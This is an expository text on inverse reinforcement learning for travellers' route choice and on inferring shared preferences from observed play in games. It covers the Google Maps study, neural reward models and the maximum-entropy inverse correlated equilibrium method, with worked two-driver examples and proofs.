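For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, the 16% relative improvement that Barnes reported. An exact match is a strict standard because the average car trip has about 100 segments and one wrong segment counts as a failure. Overlap, measured as the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number in either, rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%. The 24% figure is for two-wheelers such as scooters and mopeds, and comes from only the nine metropolitan areas. The team had no worldwide data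 for two-wheelers, although it describes the improvement as global in its summaries.

With the most flexible reward, the algorithms that allow for noisy behaviour again performed similarly. The hybrid predicted 50.3% of car trips exactly, the path model 50.1% and the action-based model 49.9%. A variant of maximum margin planning predicted 46.8%. The team calls the hybrid's lead over the next-best algorithms statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

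Most of the improvement came from the segment adjustments, which account for almost all of the 360 million parameters in the final model. Many of the largest adjustments correct errors in the map. For example, the map marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and people regularly drive through, so the model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment. This improves the suggested route, but it reflects drivers' knowledge that the road was open rather than their preferences.

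A model that often predicts the exact route can also give poor probabilities. In the nine areas, using segment adjustments instead of a weighted sum of features increased exact matches for driving but raised the log loss from 3.9 to 26.7. Combining the adjustments with a neural network reduced the log loss to 2.9. Log loss therefore matters as well as the match rate when forecasting how traffic will divide among routes.

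The trips came from people navigating with Google Maps, so the app had already suggested a route to them. Tran and colleagues note that routes selected by a platform may not reveal the wider population's preferences. They also call the study preprint evidence, although *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2024. Their concern that outsiders can't check the proprietary data still applies. Barnes reported that the model also did well in live experiments with users, but gave no figures.

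### Neural reward models for route choice

A weighted sum of features can't represent drivers who avoid small roads only when far from their destination, unless the analyst adds a feature for that combination. In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) used neural networks to learn such combinations. In their model, the reward for a move depends on the road, the turn and the context of the trip, including the distance left to travel.

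The method uses adversarial training, in which one neural network generates routes and another learns to distinguish the generated moves from recorded ones. The second network contains the reward function, and the first adjusts its routes to increase that reward. The two train in alternation, so that the generated routes come to resemble the recorded ones. This avoids solving the soft recursion for every trial reward function, but on a small road network, fitting 10,000 trips took about five hours, compared with four minutes for recursive logit.

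Zhao and Liang used 24,470 taxi trips on 712 road segments in Shanghai. They excluded trips of fewer than 15 segments because about 80% of those followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. On the longer trips, their model predicted better than recursive logit and than logit models that choose from a list of routes. It was also the most accurate for destinations absent from the training data. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, a network that copied recorded moves did much worse than the other models on these destinations, but with 10,000 trips it did about as well as the reward-based model. This supports inferring rewards when data are scarce.

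The comparison was not entirely equal, however, because the neural model received features of the shortest path from each road to the destination, including its length and number of turns. Recursive logit received only features of the roads and turns themselves, though its recursion accounts for the rest of the trip. The remaining distance had by far the largest influence on the learned reward, and the neural model could do much worse without the destination features. The reward therefore combines tastes for different roads with part of the solution to the planning problem, and the analyst must recompute that part whenever the network changes.

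Zhao and Liang also tested whether letting preferences differ between drivers improves the model. For the 50 taxis with the most trips, they added a learned set of numbers describing each driver. The average log probability of the recorded route rose from −4.21 to −3.87, so the model typically gave that route 1.4 times as much probability. A single reward function for everyone therefore misses some differences between drivers.

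Much of the newer work reviewed by Tran and colleagues deals with whole days of travel instead of single trips. In 2025 Liu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to generate daily schedules from a large travel survey, and their model also worked for contexts held out of training. The survey covered only one day per person, so it can't show whether the inferred preferences are stable. In 2026 Liang and colleagues turned a policy learned from Singapore survey data into readable rules. Tran and colleagues caution that such rules describe the model's policy, which may not reflect people's true utility.

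Other recent results concern prediction more than preferences. In 2026, Vo and colleagues estimated passenger flows in two cities by combining surveys with smart-card records, and checked the estimates against data they had not used for fitting. The same year, Mo and colleagues prompted language models to predict people's mode of transport and the purpose of their trips. These predictions were competitive when labelled examples were scarce, but the advantage shrank as training data grew.

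### Tolls, closures and new cities

Nearly all these results come from testing the model on held-out trips, which the analyst sets aside before fitting. Tran and colleagues argue that a random split is often inadequate because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both the fitting and test data. A model can then do well by memorising local habits. The Google team split its trips by date instead, but all the trips came from the same two weeks.

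Testing on held-out trips also can't show how drivers would respond to a new toll. None of the 22 Pittsburgh features measures money, so predicting the effect of a $2 toll would require other evidence of how many extra seconds drivers would travel to save $2. Even a model with a price feature can't learn its weight if every driver in the data faced the same prices.

A closure is easier to represent, because the analyst can remove the road and compute the routes again. Zhao and Liang did this for a road segment in Shanghai, but had no record of drivers facing that closure. The Pittsburgh researchers had reports of real closures, but added them to the model at the same time as the time of day and the day of the week, so the rise in turn accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2% doesn't show how well the model predicts what drivers do at a closed road. Oyama used fitted models of pedestrians to simulate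 changes to streets and concluded that the choice of location matters, but had no observations of pedestrians responding to those changes.

Segment adjustments could make such predictions worse. If someone began closing the Nottingham gate, the model would keep predicting routes through it because of the learned adjustment, until the team retrained the model or corrected the map. A large closure or toll may also divert enough traffic to change travel times on other roads, so the analyst would need a model of how drivers affect one another.

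Most of the evidence suggests that learned costs transfer poorly to new places. Performance fell when the Google team applied costs learned in one region to another, so the team rejected the idea of training in a small area and using the results worldwide. The fall could mean that drivers' tastes differ between regions, or that the same features describe different road conditions. The segment adjustments can't transfer at all, because each belongs to one particular road. Zhao and Liang tested new destinations only within the same part of Shanghai and left new cities to future research.

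Tran and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strongest for planning on large networks, learning rewards that depend on context, reconstructing incomplete trips and generating daily schedules, but "remains limited for actual interventions and transfer across networks". They recommend fitting a model before a toll, closure or change of service, then predicting what people do afterwards without refitting it. They add that a model could pass this test without showing whether the change made travellers better off.

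## The inverse equilibrium problem for many choosers

The path model takes each road's travel time as given, so it cannot represent drivers who slow one another down. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) extended the maximum-entropy approach to games, in which each person's outcome depends on what the others do. A longer version with the same title (2018), which first appeared in 2013, adds several variants.

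A small game illustrates the method. Every morning two drivers travel to the same office, and each takes either the highway or a local road. The highway takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 minutes if both do. The local road always takes 15 minutes.

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Minutes for driver 1 | Minutes for driver 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Highway | 20 | 20 |
| Highway | Local | 10 | 15 |
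| Local | Highway | 15 | 10 |
| Local | Local | 15 | 15 |

The analyst sees that the drivers always take different routes. Each driver takes the highway on half the mornings, so each averages 12.5 minutes.

### Why one driver at a time is not enough

Driver 1 took the local road only on mornings when the highway would have taken 20 minutes, but a path model fitted to driver 1 alone uses only the times of recorded trips. Those were 10 minutes on the highway and 15 on the local road, and driver 1 made equally many trips on each. The odds, exp(5θ), must therefore equal 1, so θ = 0, which wrongly implies that driver 1 doesn't care about time.

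The analyst could instead treat the other driver as random, like the barriers at the level crossing, with a 50% probability of being on the highway. Both roads then average 15 minutes, so every value of θ fits. This model also has trouble with forecasts, because driver 1 has no fixed environment to optimise against. The barriers stay down half the time whatever drivers want, but driver 2's choice depends on driver 2's own costs and on what driver 1 is likely to do. If a new lane speeds up the highway, both drivers may change their habits, and the 50% from the old data would then no longer apply.

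Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that an imitator with the expert's feature totals earns the same reward also weakens with many choosers. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, prove that for a single chooser, equal reward means equal regret, where regret is the most the chooser could gain by acting differently. This gain is the best achievable reward minus the reward received. Nobody else affects the best achievable reward, so it is the same for the imitator and the expert and cancels when their regrets are compared.

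With two drivers it does not cancel. Suppose each driver tosses a coin every morning to choose a road. Each then averages 15 minutes and has nothing to gain by changing, because both roads average 15. A prediction that both drivers always take the local road matches these totals exactly. But the highway would then be empty, so either driver could save 5 minutes by switching to it.

Games with several steps can be worse. Tang and colleagues construct one in which an imitator copies a coordinator's instructions in every situation that arises, but gives different instructions in a situation that would arise only if a player disobeyed. Nobody gains by disobeying the original instructions, but one player can gain H − 2 units of reward by disobeying the copy in a game of H steps. Even unlimited records of the coordinator's play would not reveal the problem, because they don't show how the coordinator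 would have responded to disobedience. Tang and colleagues therefore offer two algorithms, one for records that cover every situation and one for cases where an expert can answer questions about the missing situations. They credit the idea of comparing regrets to Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, who applied it to games where everyone acts once, at the same time.

### Games with unknown weights

In such a game, each player i picks an action from a finite list, and the outcome a consists of everyone's actions. Game theorists usually assume a known utility for every player and outcome. Waugh and colleagues assume instead that the analyst can measure features uᵢ(a) of each outcome for each player, such as minutes, distance and fuel, and that utility is a weighted sum of them:

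uᵢ(a | w) = w · uᵢ(a).

The analyst does not know the weights w, which all players share. An analyst who thinks tastes differ can give each player a separate set of features. The two drivers have one feature, minutes, so w is a single number, the reward from an extra minute, and is presumably negative.

A joint strategy σ gives a probability for every outcome, and the players need not choose independently. The drivers' observed joint strategy puts 50% on each of the two split outcomes, while two independent coin tosses would put 25% on each of the four outcomes. Waugh and colleagues compare a joint strategy to a traffic light that draws an outcome at random and shows each player only their own part. Players can also coordinate without a light or any communication, because their play can become coordinated if they play repeatedly and each follows a simple learning rule.

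A deviation is a rule by which one player replaces the action that the light shows. The switch x→y plays y whenever the light shows x and otherwise obeys. A fixed deviation plays y whatever the light shows. If player i adopts deviation f and the others obey, player i's features change by

r_f(a) = uᵢ(f(a)) − uᵢ(a).

These changes are the regret features of f. A player doesn't see the whole outcome and must judge a deviation by its average effect, r_f(σ). Multiplying this average by the weights gives the expected gain in utility, and the regret of a joint strategy is the largest such gain for any player:

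Regret(σ | w) = the maximum over f in Φ of w · r_f(σ),

where Φ is the set of deviations under consideration.

Switching from the highway to the local road turns driver 1's 10-minute trip into a 15-minute one on half the mornings and changes nothing on the other half, so it adds 2.5 minutes on average. Switching from the local road to the highway also adds 2.5 minutes on average, because it turns a 15-minute trip into a shared one of 20 minutes on half the mornings. Driver 2's switches have the same effects. Waugh and colleagues also count the switch from an action to itself, which adds 0 minutes. The regret of the observed play is therefore the larger of 0 and 2.5w, which is zero for drivers who dislike longer trips.

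Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A joint strategy is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains from any deviation, and an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player gains more than ε. The better-known Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players randomise independently. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games*, prefer the correlated version for traffic because drivers often coordinate to some extent. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute, since a linear programme finds one efficiently, while finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

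For games as small as this one, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use a complete description of the set of correlated equilibria. If the drivers dislike travel time, the set has five corners. At two corners, one driver always gets the highway, a different driver at each. At a third, all four outcomes are equally likely. At each of the last two, three outcomes have probability one third, and the excluded outcome is sharing the highway at one corner and sharing the local road at the other. The observed play lies halfway between the first two corners.

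### Strong rationality

The usual inverse problem for games is to find payoffs that make the observed play an equilibrium. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) that a payoff of zero for every outcome always qualifies, just as a zero reward does for a single chooser. Waugh and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which predictions are safe whatever the weights are.

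They assume that players prefer one joint strategy to another when it has less regret under their true weights w*. The players' own regret need not be zero. Since the analyst does not know w*, a prediction σ̂ has to pass the test under all weights:

Regret(σ̂ | w) ≤ Regret(σ | w) for every w,

where σ is the play that the analyst observed. Waugh and colleagues call this strong rationality.

The condition is sufficient because it covers the true weights, w*. The prediction therefore has no more regret under w* than the observed play, so the players do not prefer what they did to what the analyst predicts.

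The condition is also necessary for an analyst who knows nothing about the weights. If a prediction σ̂ violates it, then Regret(σ̂ | w) > Regret(σ | w) for some w. Players with those weights would prefer the observed play σ, and the analyst cannot rule out that these are the true weights.

Suppose the analyst predicts that both drivers always take the highway. Either could save 5 minutes by switching, so at w = −1 the regret is 5, compared with 0 for the observed play. Drivers who dislike delay would therefore prefer the observed play. A prediction that driver 1 always takes the highway and driver 2 always takes the local road is a correlated equilibrium for drivers who dislike delay, but it fails at w = 1. A driver who enjoyed sitting in traffic could get 5 extra minutes of it by switching, compared with only 2.5 on average under the observed play.

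The guarantee that a prediction is "no worse" applies only to regret. If the drivers toss coins, they have no regret, but they average 15 minutes instead of 12.5. Most drivers would mind the difference, but under the assumption they are indifferent. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that strong rationality implies no preference among correlated equilibria, even though there can be infinitely many with very different total utilities.

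### From all possible weights to a polytope

Strong rationality is hard to impose directly. For any one w, it is a set of linear conditions on the prediction, but there are infinitely many w. A programme that treats both w and σ̂ as unknown must multiply them, which makes it non-convex. Waugh and colleagues removed w with a duality argument.

Take one deviation f and write b = r_f(σ̂) for its regret features under the prediction. For each deviation g, write a_g = r_g(σ) for its regret features under the observed play. Strong rationality requires that

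b · w ≤ the maximum over g of a_g · w, for every w.

This holds if and only if b is a weighted average of the observed regret features:

b = Σ η_g a_g, where every η_g ≥ 0 and Σ η_g = 1.

One direction is easy. If b is such an average, then b · w is an average of the numbers a_g · w, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

For the other direction, imagine an opponent who looks for weights that violate the condition. The opponent chooses w and a number t to maximise b · w − t, subject to t ≥ a_g · w for every g. If the condition holds, the opponent can do no better than zero, which w = 0 and t = 0 achieve. Now attach a multiplier η_g ≥ 0 to each constraint. The Lagrangian is

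b · w − t + Σ η_g (t − a_g · w) = (b − Σ η_g a_g) · w + (Σ η_g − 1) t.

If either bracket is nonzero, the opponent can make this expression arbitrarily large by choosing an extreme w or t. Multipliers therefore give a finite bound only if b = Σ η_g a_g and Σ η_g = 1. By the duality theorem for linear programmes, such multipliers exist whenever the opponent's maximum is finite. Here the maximum is zero, so the multipliers exist, and they are the averaging weights.

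The result can also be seen geometrically. Each deviation's observed regret features form a point, and the weighted averages of these points fill the smallest convex shape that contains them all. If b lies outside that shape, it lies further out than every observed point in some direction, and that direction is a set of weights under which the prediction has more regret.

Applying this to every deviation gives the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope, or ICE polytope, the set of all σ̂ for which

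r_f(σ̂) = Σ η_f(g) r_g(σ) for every f in Φ,

where the sum runs over the deviations g, and σ̂ and each η_f consist of non-negative numbers that add up to one. The analyst can calculate r_g(σ) from the data, so the equations are linear in the unknowns σ̂ and η. The polytope is never empty because it always contains the observed play, for which each deviation can simply match itself.

(Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use "ICE" for a different method, which Bestick and colleagues published in 2013. It looks for utilities that make the observed play an approximate correlated equilibrium.)

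For the two drivers, the observed points are 0 and 2.5, so every switch must add between 0 and 2.5 minutes on average. Write HL for the probability that driver 1 takes the highway and driver 2 the local road, and so on. Driver 1's switch from the highway to the local road adds 5 minutes when driver 1 is alone on the highway and saves 5 when both are there, so the condition is

0 ≤ 5HL − 5HH ≤ 2.5.

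Together, this condition and the corresponding ones for the other three switches mean that each split outcome must be at least as likely as each shared one, and at most 50 percentage points more likely.

### How the prediction loses the drivers' coordination

Many joint strategies satisfy these conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the most entropy. As in the single-chooser case, this strategy minimizes the worst-case log loss, but here the possible true strategies must also satisfy strong rationality.

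The uniform distribution, with 25% on each outcome, has more entropy than any other distribution over four outcomes. It also satisfies the conditions. Switching from the highway to the local road saves 5 minutes on a quarter of mornings and adds 5 on another quarter, so it adds 0 on average, as do the other switches. The model therefore keeps none of the observed coordination. It predicts that the drivers share the highway on a quarter of mornings and the local road on another quarter, although neither ever happened.

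*Maximum Entropy Correlated Equilibria* (Ortiz, Schapire and Kakade, 2007) studies the correlated equilibrium with the most entropy in games with known utilities. Knowing the weight would not have helped, because for drivers who dislike minutes of travel, that equilibrium is also the uniform distribution.

The result depends on the do-nothing switch. Without it, the only observed point is 2.5, so every switch must add exactly 2.5 minutes, and only the observed play satisfies that. Counting the do-nothing switch is reasonable because a player can always obey the light. But regret is then never below zero, so drivers who would lose 2.5 minutes by switching have the same regret as drivers who would lose nothing.

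In an earlier paper, *Inverse Correlated Equilibrium for Matrix Games*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell found a milder loss of coordination in the game of Chicken. Two cars meet at an intersection. A car that goes straight while the other stops gains 1, a car that stops gets 0, and both lose 10 if both go straight. In the observed play, exactly one car always goes, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. In the prediction, each car goes alone a third of the time, both stop 30% of the time, and they crash 4% of the time. Waugh and colleagues describe this as another correlated equilibrium. Their rounded figures are very close to one, since a driver who always stopped instead of going straight would gain only 0.04 on average.

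A second feature can restore the coordination. Suppose the highway has a $2 toll, and the analyst adds dollars to the features. Under the observed play, switching from the highway to the local road adds 2.5 minutes and saves $1 on average, while the opposite switch adds 2.5 minutes and costs $1. Plotted by time and money, these two switches and the do-nothing switch form a triangle. Under the uniform distribution, leaving the highway saves $1 and adds no time, which puts it outside the triangle.

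The case of drivers who value 2.5 minutes at exactly $1 shows why. Under the observed play, they gain nothing by leaving the highway, because the money they save just offsets the time they lose. Under any other joint strategy, their gain from leaving is proportional to the probability that both drivers are on the highway, so that probability must be zero. Similarly, the case of drivers who like paying tolls at this rate rules out both being on the local road. The limit of 2.5 minutes then fixes the split at 50/50.

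Tang and colleagues prove that a prediction must reproduce the observed play exactly if it has the same regret as that play under every possible utility function and every deviation. A richer set of features therefore preserves more of the observed coordination, but it also makes it harder for the model to generalise from a small sample.

### Matching utilities and regrets

The analyst can also preserve the players' utilities directly, by requiring each player's expected features to equal the observed ones:

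uᵢ(σ̂) = uᵢ(σ) for every player i.

This is feature matching applied to each player separately, so it leaves every player's expected utility unchanged under any weights. For the two drivers, it restores the observed play. Each must average 12.5 minutes, for a total of 25. The two trips total 25 minutes when the drivers split, 30 when both take the local road and 40 when both take the highway, so the drivers must always split to average 25. Driver 1's average, 10HL + 15LH = 12.5, then requires HL and LH to have a probability of 50% each.

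Utility matching works this well because the observed play happens to have the lowest possible total. If the drivers had tossed coins, requiring 15 minutes each would also have allowed both to take the local road every day, with 5 minutes of regret. The regret conditions are therefore still needed alongside utility matching.

Regret matching requires each deviation f to have the same regret under the prediction as under the observed play, r_f(σ̂) = r_f(σ). The prediction and the observed play then have equal regret under all weights. For the drivers, every switch must add exactly 2.5 minutes, so the observed play is again the only possible prediction.

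Waugh and colleagues started from this condition in their earlier paper and found it too tight for small games. With N players, A actions each and K features, the number of conditions is on the order of NA²K, while the number of outcomes is Aᴺ. With two players, the conditions may outnumber the outcomes, and the model reproduces the data. With ten players, three actions and one feature, there are about 90 conditions for 59,049 outcomes, which leaves plenty of room to generalise. In the same paper, they also tried a looser condition that limited regret at selected weights. The number of those weights could grow exponentially with the number of features, a problem the ICE polytope avoids.

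Regret matching also requires more than equal regret. Waugh and colleagues give the example of a single player with three actions, worth 0, 1 and 1, who always picks the second. Predicting that the player always picks the third gives the same regret but different regret features.

An intermediate version compares each switch only with switches by the same player. The prediction then can't increase any player's regret, whereas the standard polytope limits only the largest regret among all players.

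A further variant uses knowledge about tastes. The standard condition protects players with any weights, including drivers who enjoy traffic jams. If the analyst restates the features so that more of each is better, such as minutes saved, and is sure that no weight is negative, the duality argument gives an inequality instead:

r_f(σ̂) ≤ Σ η_f(g) r_g(σ) for every f in Φ.

Waugh and colleagues prove a version for any convex set of possible weights that includes zero. In the two-driver example with minutes as the only feature, a switch must still add at least 0 minutes but may now add more than 2.5. The prediction can be any correlated equilibrium for drivers who dislike minutes, including those where driver 1 always gets the highway.

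Knowing more about tastes thus loosens the conditions, because there are fewer kinds of player to protect. In the version with a toll, drivers who dislike both minutes and tolls still rule out sharing the highway, but nobody is left to rule out sharing the local road. The maximum-entropy prediction then gives one third to each of the remaining three outcomes:

| Conditions on the prediction | Both on highway | Split | Both on local road | Average minutes |
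|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rationality, minutes only | 25% | 50% | 25% | 15 |
| Strong rationality, minutes and toll | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12.5 |
| Minutes and toll, both known to be disliked | 0% | 67% | 33% | 13.3 |
| Utility matching | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12.5 |
| Regret matching | 0% | 100% | 0% | 12.5 |

### Guarantees for approximate equilibria

If the observed play is an ε-equilibrium under the true weights, then every strongly rational prediction is one too, because its regret is no larger. The strength of this guarantee depends on the deviations in Φ.

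A player with more than two actions can replace several of them at once, for instance by taking the coast road whenever the light shows the highway and the bridge whenever it shows the tunnel. In a correlated equilibrium, no such rule can make a player better off on average. A player with ten actions has ten billion such rules but only 100 switches from one action to another, counting those that change nothing.

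Waugh and colleagues proved that an analyst who uses only the switches still gets a guarantee, though a weaker one. Every rule consists of one switch for each action. The light shows a player only one action at a time, so the expected gain from a rule is the sum of the gains from its switches, which is at most A times the largest of them. If the observed play is an ε-correlated equilibrium, a prediction from the polytope for all rules is also an ε-correlated equilibrium, while a prediction from the polytope for switches is an Aε-correlated equilibrium. With four routes, if no driver could gain more than the equivalent of half a minute under the observed play, none could gain more than the equivalent of two minutes under the prediction from switches. If the observed play is an exact equilibrium, ε is zero, so the prediction is an exact equilibrium too.

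For two players who divide a fixed total C, fixed deviations lead to a guarantee about independent play. Suppose the observed play is an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that the players randomise independently and neither can gain more than ε. The prediction σ̂ may still be a coordinated joint strategy. Let x̂ and ŷ be the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 use their actions in it. If player 1 ignores the light and plays some strategy x, player 2 goes on obeying and so plays ŷ on average. The same applies if player 2 ignores the light and plays ŷ. Because the prediction has at most ε regret,

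u₁(x, ŷ) ≤ u₁(σ̂) + ε and u₂(x̂, ŷ) ≤ u₂(σ̂) + ε.

Adding these gives u₁(x, ŷ) + u₂(x̂, ŷ) ≤ C + 2ε. Since u₂(x̂, ŷ) = C − u₁(x̂, ŷ), it follows that

u₁(x, ŷ) − u₁(x̂, ŷ) ≤ 2ε.

Player 1 therefore gains at most 2ε by deviating from x̂, and the same argument applies to player 2. If the players randomise independently with the predicted frequencies instead of coordinating, their strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

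This argument fails for the two drivers because their total is not fixed. Suppose they always split, with driver 1 on the highway on 60% of mornings and driver 2 on the other 40%. Neither gains by deviating. If they kept these frequencies but chose independently, driver 1 would share the highway on 40% of the mornings it took it. The highway would then average 14 minutes for driver 1, against 15 for the local road, so driver 1 would do better to take the highway every day.

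## Predicting play in games with the maximum-entropy method

The ICE polytope usually contains infinitely many joint strategies, and Waugh and colleagues predict the one with the most entropy. An analyst can find it by hand for two drivers, but seven drivers with four routes each have 4⁷ = 16,384 possible joint outcomes, so the analyst needs an algorithm. The analyst may also have only a few mornings of data.

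### One set of weights for each deviation

The derivation resembles the one for paths. Each constraint says that deviation f must have the same regret features under the prediction σ̂ as some weighted average of the deviations under the observed play σ. Attaching a vector of multipliers θ_f to each constraint gives the Lagrangian

H(σ̂) − Σ_f θ_f · [r_f(σ̂) − Σ_g η_f(g) r_g(σ)].

Maximising this over σ̂, whose probabilities must add to one, gives

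σ̂(a) = exp(−Σ_f θ_f · r_f(a)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) sums the exponentials over all joint outcomes. The product θ_f · r_f(a) is what a player with weights θ_f would gain from deviation f in outcome a. In the path model, a path is unlikely if it costs a lot. Here, an outcome is unlikely if players would gain a lot by deviating from it.

The Lagrangian is linear in the averaging weights η_f, so its maximum puts all the weight on the deviation g with the largest θ_f · r_g(σ). That largest value is the regret of the observed play for players with weights θ_f. The remaining task, called the dual problem, is to find the θ's that minimise

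Σ_f Regret(σ | θ_f) + ln Z(θ).

This function is convex, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global minimum, and its lowest value equals the entropy of the best prediction. The dual also has far fewer unknowns than the original problem. Each of the seven drivers can replace any of four routes with any of the other three, which makes 84 switches. With four features, the dual has 336 unknown weights. The original problem has over 23,000 unknowns because it needs a probability for every outcome and an averaging weight for every pair of switches.

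### The gradient loop

A version of the two-driver game shows how the search works. The highway now takes 8 minutes for a lone driver and 18 minutes when both use it, while the local road still takes 15. The drivers again always take different roads, and each gets the highway on half the mornings. Under this play, switching from the highway to the local road adds 3.5 minutes on average, and the opposite switch adds 1.5. The uniform distribution is no longer in the polytope, because under it a driver who moved from the local road to the highway would save a minute on average.

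The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the prediction σ̂ from the current weights.
2. For each deviation f, find the deviation g that would gain most under the observed play, as judged by the weights θ_f.
3. Calculate the gradient for θ_f, which is r_g(σ) − r_f(σ̂).
4. Subtract a small multiple of the gradient from θ_f, using smaller multiples in later rounds.

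In the first round, the prediction is uniform. For the switch from the local road to the highway, all the observed deviations tie because the weights are zero, so the algorithm can pick the do-nothing switch. The gradient is 0 − (−1) = 1, which pushes the weight below zero and makes extra minutes count as a loss. The weight keeps falling until the predicted switch no longer saves any time, at about −0.05 per minute.

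The weight for the opposite switch stays near zero. If it becomes positive, the predicted increase is compared with the observed 3.5 minutes, which is larger, so the gradient step lowers the weight. If it becomes negative, the comparison is with the do-nothing switch, and the step raises the weight. Because the function has a kink at zero, the weight would oscillate forever if the steps didn't shrink.

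The final prediction is that the drivers take different roads on 61% of mornings, both take the highway on 26%, and both take the local road on 13%. The last figure has fallen furthest from the uniform 25% because, when both take the local road, either driver could save 7 minutes by switching to the empty highway.

The two switches end up with different weights, so the solution doesn't contain a single cost per minute. In 2011, Waugh and colleagues suggested estimating the players' utility by averaging the weight vectors, with larger vectors counting more. They presented the method as a way to recover a reward function as well as to predict behaviour. In the later version, the abstract mentions only predicting and generalising behaviour, and the discussion of related work calls behaviour "the only observable quantity".

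The slowest part is computing Z and the predicted regrets, which requires summing over all joint outcomes in every round. This is easy for 16,384 outcomes, but twenty drivers with four routes each would have about 1.1 trillion. Waugh and colleagues point out that the work grows only polynomially with the number of players if their interactions form a sparse, tree-like network or if the game unfolds over a fixed number of stages. A city's traffic may have neither structure, since any driver can delay any other.

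Comparing each deviation only with itself, as in regret matching, removes the kinks. The regret term becomes θ_f · r_f(σ), and the dual becomes an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit of the exponential model, which faster algorithms can solve.

### From one game to another

The same players may face different games, as when rain slows some roads or a hotel chain operates in many counties. The conditional version of the method assumes that the players know which game they are playing. It predicts a joint strategy for each game and averages the regret and the entropy over games, so ln Z in the dual also becomes an average. Because the weights are the same in every game, observations from one game help to predict play in the others.

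This works if the deviations mean the same thing everywhere, as "open a hotel instead of doing nothing" does in any county. "Take the highway instead of the local road" means nothing in a town without a highway. To predict play in a game with different actions, Waugh and colleagues assume that the players' regret carries over:

Regret in the new game(σ̂ | w) ≤ κ × Regret in the old game(σ | w) for every w,

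where κ is a positive constant. Preferences under which people did well in the old game should then be preferences under which they do well in the new one. The programme is almost the same as before, with deviations from the new game on the left of each constraint and observed deviations from the old game on the right. The analyst has to solve it afresh for every new game.

The prediction problem may have no exact solution. Suppose a new lane lets the highway carry any amount of traffic in 5 minutes, while the local road still takes 15. If both drivers always take the highway, switching would add 10 minutes to a driver's trip, whereas it added at most 3.5 under the old play, so drivers who enjoy traffic would have more regret than before. If either driver sometimes takes the local road, drivers who dislike traffic would have some regret, when before they had none.

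Waugh and colleagues therefore allow the constraints to fail by up to ν and maximise the entropy minus Cν, where C sets the penalty. They prove that the regret then exceeds the limit by at most ν‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. But with κ = 1 and a heavy penalty, the method strangely predicts that each driver in this example takes the local road about a third of the time, although it is always 10 minutes slower. An analyst who is sure that nobody enjoys traffic can drop the condition that covers drivers who do, and the method then predicts that everyone takes the highway.

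### How many observations it takes

The method uses the observed play only to calculate the average regret features of each deviation. The analyst needs good estimates of those averages, and can do without an estimate of the probability of every joint outcome. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, gives a sufficient number of observations:

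T ≥ (1 / 2ε²) ln(2|Φ|K / δ),

where |Φ| is the number of deviations, K the number of features, ε the tolerance and δ the probability of exceeding it. For the seven drivers, with 84 switches, four features, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 50 × ln(13,440), or about 476 observations. With fourteen drivers, the number of joint outcomes rises from 16,384 to 268 million, but the bound rises only to 510.

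The tolerance of 0.1 multiplies Δ‖w‖₁, where Δ is the largest possible regret measured on any single feature. If Δ is 20 minutes and the absolute weights add up to 1, the estimated regret may be off by the equivalent of 2 minutes. An error that size is large for drivers choosing between routes a few minutes apart. Halving the error takes four times as many observations.

The 2011 paper has a more cautious bound, with 2/ε² in place of 1/(2ε²), which gives 1,902 observations for the same case. The larger number is the safe one if a switch can raise or lower a feature by as much as Δ, because the values then span 2Δ. Both bounds concern the estimates of regret and do not guarantee an accurate forecast, which also depends on how well the features and the rationality assumption suit the players.

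### A simulated rush hour

Waugh and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated game with seven drivers and four routes home. The features were travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped. The drivers' utility depended mainly on travel time and slightly on fuel, and they played an approximate correlated equilibrium chosen to maximise their total utility.

Waugh and colleagues compared their maximum-entropy game model, MaxEnt ICE, with three other methods. The first counted how often each joint outcome occurred and smoothed the frequencies, the second used logistic regression to predict outcomes from their utility features, and the third fitted the path model's single-chooser approach separately to each driver. MaxEnt ICE had the lowest log loss when data were scarce. It came close to its best performance after only 16 observations, a thousandth of the number of possible outcomes.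 Counting overtook it only after about 10,000 observations.

With enough observations, counting predicts play better than the maximum-entropy method because the method's rationality assumption is false in this game. The method assumes that players are indifferent between equilibria with equal regret, but these drivers played the one with the highest total utility. Without additional constraints, such as utility matching, the method would not reach the true distribution with any amount of data. The 2011 paper took the results as evidence that the assumptions were reasonable, while the later version acknowledges that the rationality assumption is false here. The method's success with 16 observations shows that it can tolerate this error. However, the experiment was designed so that the drivers had almost no regret, which favours a model based on regret.

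The second part of the experiment used data from the original game to predict play in four altered ones. Counting can't do this, so the only comparison was with logistic regression:

| Change to the game | Log loss, logistic regression | Log loss, MaxEnt ICE |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| A petrol shortage | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

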